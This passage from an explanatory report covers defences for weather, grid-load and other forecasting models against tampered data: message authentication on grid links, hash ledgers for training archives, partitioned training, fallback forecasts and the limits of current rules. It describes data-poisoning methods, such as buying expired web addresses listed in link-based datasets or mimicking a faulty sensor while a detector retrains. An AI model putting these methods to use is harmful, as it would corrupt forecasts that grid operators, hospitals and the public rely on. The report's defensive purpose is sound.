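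The service could ignore the exposed stations. In this example, the attack would move the average of all 120 stations by 0.42°C, and using only the guarded ones would prevent that. But it would also raise the ordinary error of the average from 0.09 to 0.22°C, even on days without an attack. Using the exposed stations only while they agree with the guarded ones is probably a better compromise.

An attacker can get past a check that pools readings by raising some and lowering others. In the GenCast attack, the changes to each variable had to average zero, so a check on the global average would not have detected them. Checking averages over smaller areas might have.

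### Authenticated links

IEC 62351 is a family of international security standards for communication on power grids. Its 2007 edition recommended digital signatures for messages inside substations, but signatures proved too slow for the most urgent messages. The revised standard instead uses message authentication codes, which work much like signatures except that the sender and receiver share one secret key.

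Anyone who holds the shared key can produce a valid code, so the code can't prove to an outsider which device sent a reading. A digital signature would be more useful to an auditor who examines an archive years later.

Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, tested authentication codes for the kind of message that tells a circuit breaker to open. They used a laboratory substation that connected industrial protection devices to a simulated power system. They compared the codes with a set of rules about the order and timing of messages, and then tried both together.

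| Attack | Authentication code | Order and timing rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered message | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| Old message sent again | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Flood of false messages | Stopped | Failed, then rejected true messages too | Stopped |
| Messages withheld | Missed | Detected, not stopped | Detected, not stopped |

Authentication alone does not detect an old message that is sent again, because its code is still valid. None of the methods could restore withheld messages. Herath and colleagues suggest a second network path for that.

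Checking the code took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and both checks together took 0.54. The researchers put the total added delay below 2 milliseconds, within the 3-millisecond limit that worried the operators CISA interviewed. Readings for a load forecast can arrive much later than that without harm, so delay is a weak reason to leave them unauthenticated. The researchers report whether each defence worked but not how often. They ran the checks on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, far more than many old field devices have.

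Maintenance may be a bigger obstacle. In *Study of Cybersecurity in Power Automation*, Kiran, Chaitanya and Gurrala (2026) report that many device makers do not support key parts of IEC 62351, so they placed separate security boxes in front of the devices in a realistic laboratory substation. Delays were minor, but the system took longer to recover from failures, operators needed extra steps to diagnose faults, and the boxes occasionally rejected messages while their security state was changing. The researchers conclude that such protection is often limited by the work of running it rather than by the speed of the cryptography.

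Help Net Security reports that most operators CISA interviewed found certificates difficult to manage, and that it was often unclear whether the staff who run field devices or the security team was responsible for them. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first. A safer design raises a loud alarm when a certificate expires but lets critical processes continue.

A gateway can add authentication to traffic from old devices, but the link between the device and the gateway stays exposed. CISA advises operators to sign messages broadly and to start with remote access and software updates. That order makes sense given the attack on Polish wind and solar farms, which began with poorly protected remote-access equipment.

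Authentication fails if the attacker controls the sending device. At Natanz, the worm replayed old readings from inside the controllers, so any authentication codes the controllers attached would have been valid. Securing a sufficient set of meters on a grid therefore means protecting the meters as well as their communication links.

### Records of where archived data came from

A training archive may sit in storage for years, so its owner needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A forecaster can record the hash when the archive arrives, store it where someone with access to the archive cannot replace it, and recompute it before each training run to check that it still matches.

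Legitimate revisions change the hash too. The NSA therefore recommends a ledger where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Each revision becomes a new entry signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its check before a training run, the guide advises the company to stop the run and audit the whole database.

Hashes are most useful for data from outside. Some public datasets are lists of web links rather than copies of the data, so anyone who buys an expired web address on the list controls what later users download from it. The NSA guide says that buying enough of these addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Its examples are image collections, but a weather or load dataset built from links would have the same weakness. If the publisher lists a hash for each file, users can discard any file that has changed.

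Readings that are already false when they arrive pass all these checks. Xi'an's low pollution figures would have entered the ledger with valid signatures. A forecaster could still have used the ledger afterwards to find all the readings from that station in those weeks, remove them and retrain the model.

Methods such as TimeGuard try to limit the effect of false data during training. Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about this approach. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in its accuracy, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and say that filtering the training data works less well when the attacker changes only a little of it. Attackers can also poison the detectors that watch industrial equipment, which some companies regularly retrain to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor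 during retraining can teach the detector to accept the same false signal later.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. One splits the archive into separate pieces, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A load forecaster could use the median forecast instead of a vote. With 48 pieces, an attacker who tampers with three controls only three of the 48 forecasts, so the median stays within the range of the other 45.

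Seasons make this method hard to apply to load forecasting. If each piece were one month from a four-year archive, a model trained on January would forecast July poorly. If each piece instead held every 48th day, each model would see all seasons, but 48 consecutive days of false data would corrupt every piece. The guarantee therefore protects better against tampering with a few scattered days than against a man-in-the-middle attacker who alters a feed for months.

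### Checking context data

Checks on context data have to finish within minutes or even seconds, since the forecaster uses the data almost at once. Restricting who can write to the table that supplies the model stops an outsider from adding a forged record, but not a clinician or clerk whose job includes adding records. Logging the exact context used for each forecast at least lets an investigator find a forged row after someone deletes it from the table.

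Automatic tests such as ILID and Alparslan's check for copied rows add some protection, but neither has been tried against false data designed to get past it.

For text from the web, the NSA suggests trusting a claim only when it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This works poorly for news because many sites may copy one false story within minutes. Counting original sources is safer than counting pages, but it takes longer.

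For sites such as Wikipedia, the NSA guide recommends freezing edits long enough to review them before publishing a copy of the site. A forecaster could likewise hold back new records until a second source confirms them. How much the delay matters depends on the user. A hospital that waits two days for confirmation learns of a turning point in an epidemic two days late, while a trading firm that waits ten minutes may miss the whole price movement.

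### A fallback from independent sources

When a check rejects a feed, the operator still needs a forecast. The models that Hong and colleagues tested can run without weather data, and their results suggest that leaving out a suspect weather feed might raise the average error by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

A fallback forecast can also be used to check the main one. Suppose the two have independent errors, each typically 1.5%. The difference between them is then typically 1.5 × √2, or 2.1%, and an alarm set at three times that level goes off when they differ by more than 6.4%. The alarm would almost always catch an attack that moved the main forecast by 12%, roughly the size of the errors in the Swiss experiments, but it would catch a 3% shift only about 6% of the time.

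Extreme weather can trigger false alarms in this test. During Winter Storm Elliott, load forecasts were about 10% too low without any known attack, so two forecasts made from untampered data could easily have differed by more than 6.4%. An operator who then switched to a fallback that used recent load but no weather data would probably have underestimated demand even more. An alarm is a reason to check the data, but switching to the fallback automatically could do more harm than the attack.

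The NSA recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Distinct models are not enough if they share data, as South Australia's two suppliers of temperature forecasts did. To know whether two forecasts are independent, an operator has to trace each one back to the instruments that supplied its data.

### What the rules cover

NERC's *CIP-012-2* is a binding standard for North American grid control centres. Their owners and operators must carry out a written plan to reduce the risk that someone reads, changes or cuts off certain data sent between control centres. These are the data used to monitor the grid in real time and to judge whether it is operating safely. The plan must specify the methods used, where the company applies them and how it will restore lost links. If two companies own the control centres, the plan must also specify each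 company's responsibilities.

The previous version of the CIP-012 standard covered only secrecy and unauthorised changes. From 1 July 2026, companies must also plan for lost connections, according to Ahmad's *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity*. A draft of NERC's *CIP-012-2 Implementation Guidance* (2023) says that the standard applies to high-, medium- and low-impact control centres.

This standard does not cover weather feeds, training archives, or readings on their way from a substation to the control centre. It also lets the company choose the method of protection. Its examples include encryption and limits on physical access to unencrypted parts of the network, so a company could protect a stretch of cable with a locked room instead of authenticating the messages.

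IEC 62351 is more specific about methods but takes effect less directly. Part 6 (IEC, 2020) sets out procedures and algorithms for securing substation messages and is meant to apply when the specifications for those messages refer to it. A 2025 proposal on an IEEE site would add a Part 16, with fast encryption for links inside and outside substations. Figures on adoption are scarce. CISA, as quoted by MeriTalk, refers only to "many" operators whose protocols still lack basic authentication.

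The two main documents on AI data are advisory, so a utility could ignore both without breaking a rule. Vassilev and colleagues state that the NIST catalogue is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that infrastructure operators "are encouraged" to review the joint guide from NSA and its partners.

Weather data cross borders through a system run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. The WMO says its current manual for the system gives priority to public networks such as the internet. This makes data easier to share but means that protection cannot depend on a private network. The WMO's technical instructions let a publisher restrict who downloads some data, but this doesn't show whether a reading is true. *WIS Publications* lists the WMO's main text on the information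 system as a manual, which sets out practices that members are expected to follow, and its text on information technology security as a guide, which offers advice.

US rules for financial and health data also focus on the organisations that hold the data. Regulation SCI, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, requires stock exchanges to have policies that protect the integrity of their systems. The 2003 Security Rule requires hospitals to guard electronic health records against improper alteration. Neither rule would stop someone from planting a news story or an authorised clinician from entering a false diagnosis.

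### Three proposals for weather data

In July 2026, MIT Technology Review published *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article by Kuglitsch, Dramsch and two other scientists. One of the four works on ECMWF's AI weather model. The scientists consider the present risk fairly manageable. They are more worried about someone remotely making small changes to readings from many stations, which existing quality controls struggle to catch. Careful checks take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on time.

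Their first proposal is to monitor weather stations continuously, with physical security, automatic detection of odd readings and human review. They also want faster versions of the methods that clean up long weather records. Pooled checks would suit this monitoring and produce fewer alarms than separate ones. With 100 stations reporting hourly, separate three-sigma alarms would go off by chance about six times a day, compared with once every 15 days for one alarm on a correctly calibrated average. Staff would still have to decide whether a real heatwave had caused the alarm.

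The second proposal is to place defences throughout the AI system, including tools that explain its outputs and make it more resistant to calculated changes. This proposal has the weakest support of the three. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and they warn that methods that survive such tests usually make the system less accurate on true data.

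Kuglitsch and colleagues also propose that everyone who handles the data, from station operators to the people who act on a forecast, should share responsibility and report any anomaly to the others. This would need less new technology than the other two proposals. The Paris case supports it, since the enthusiasts' early warning did not prevent the second spike. A shared warning would help only if each organisation had already decided who may suspend a station's data and which readings would replace them.
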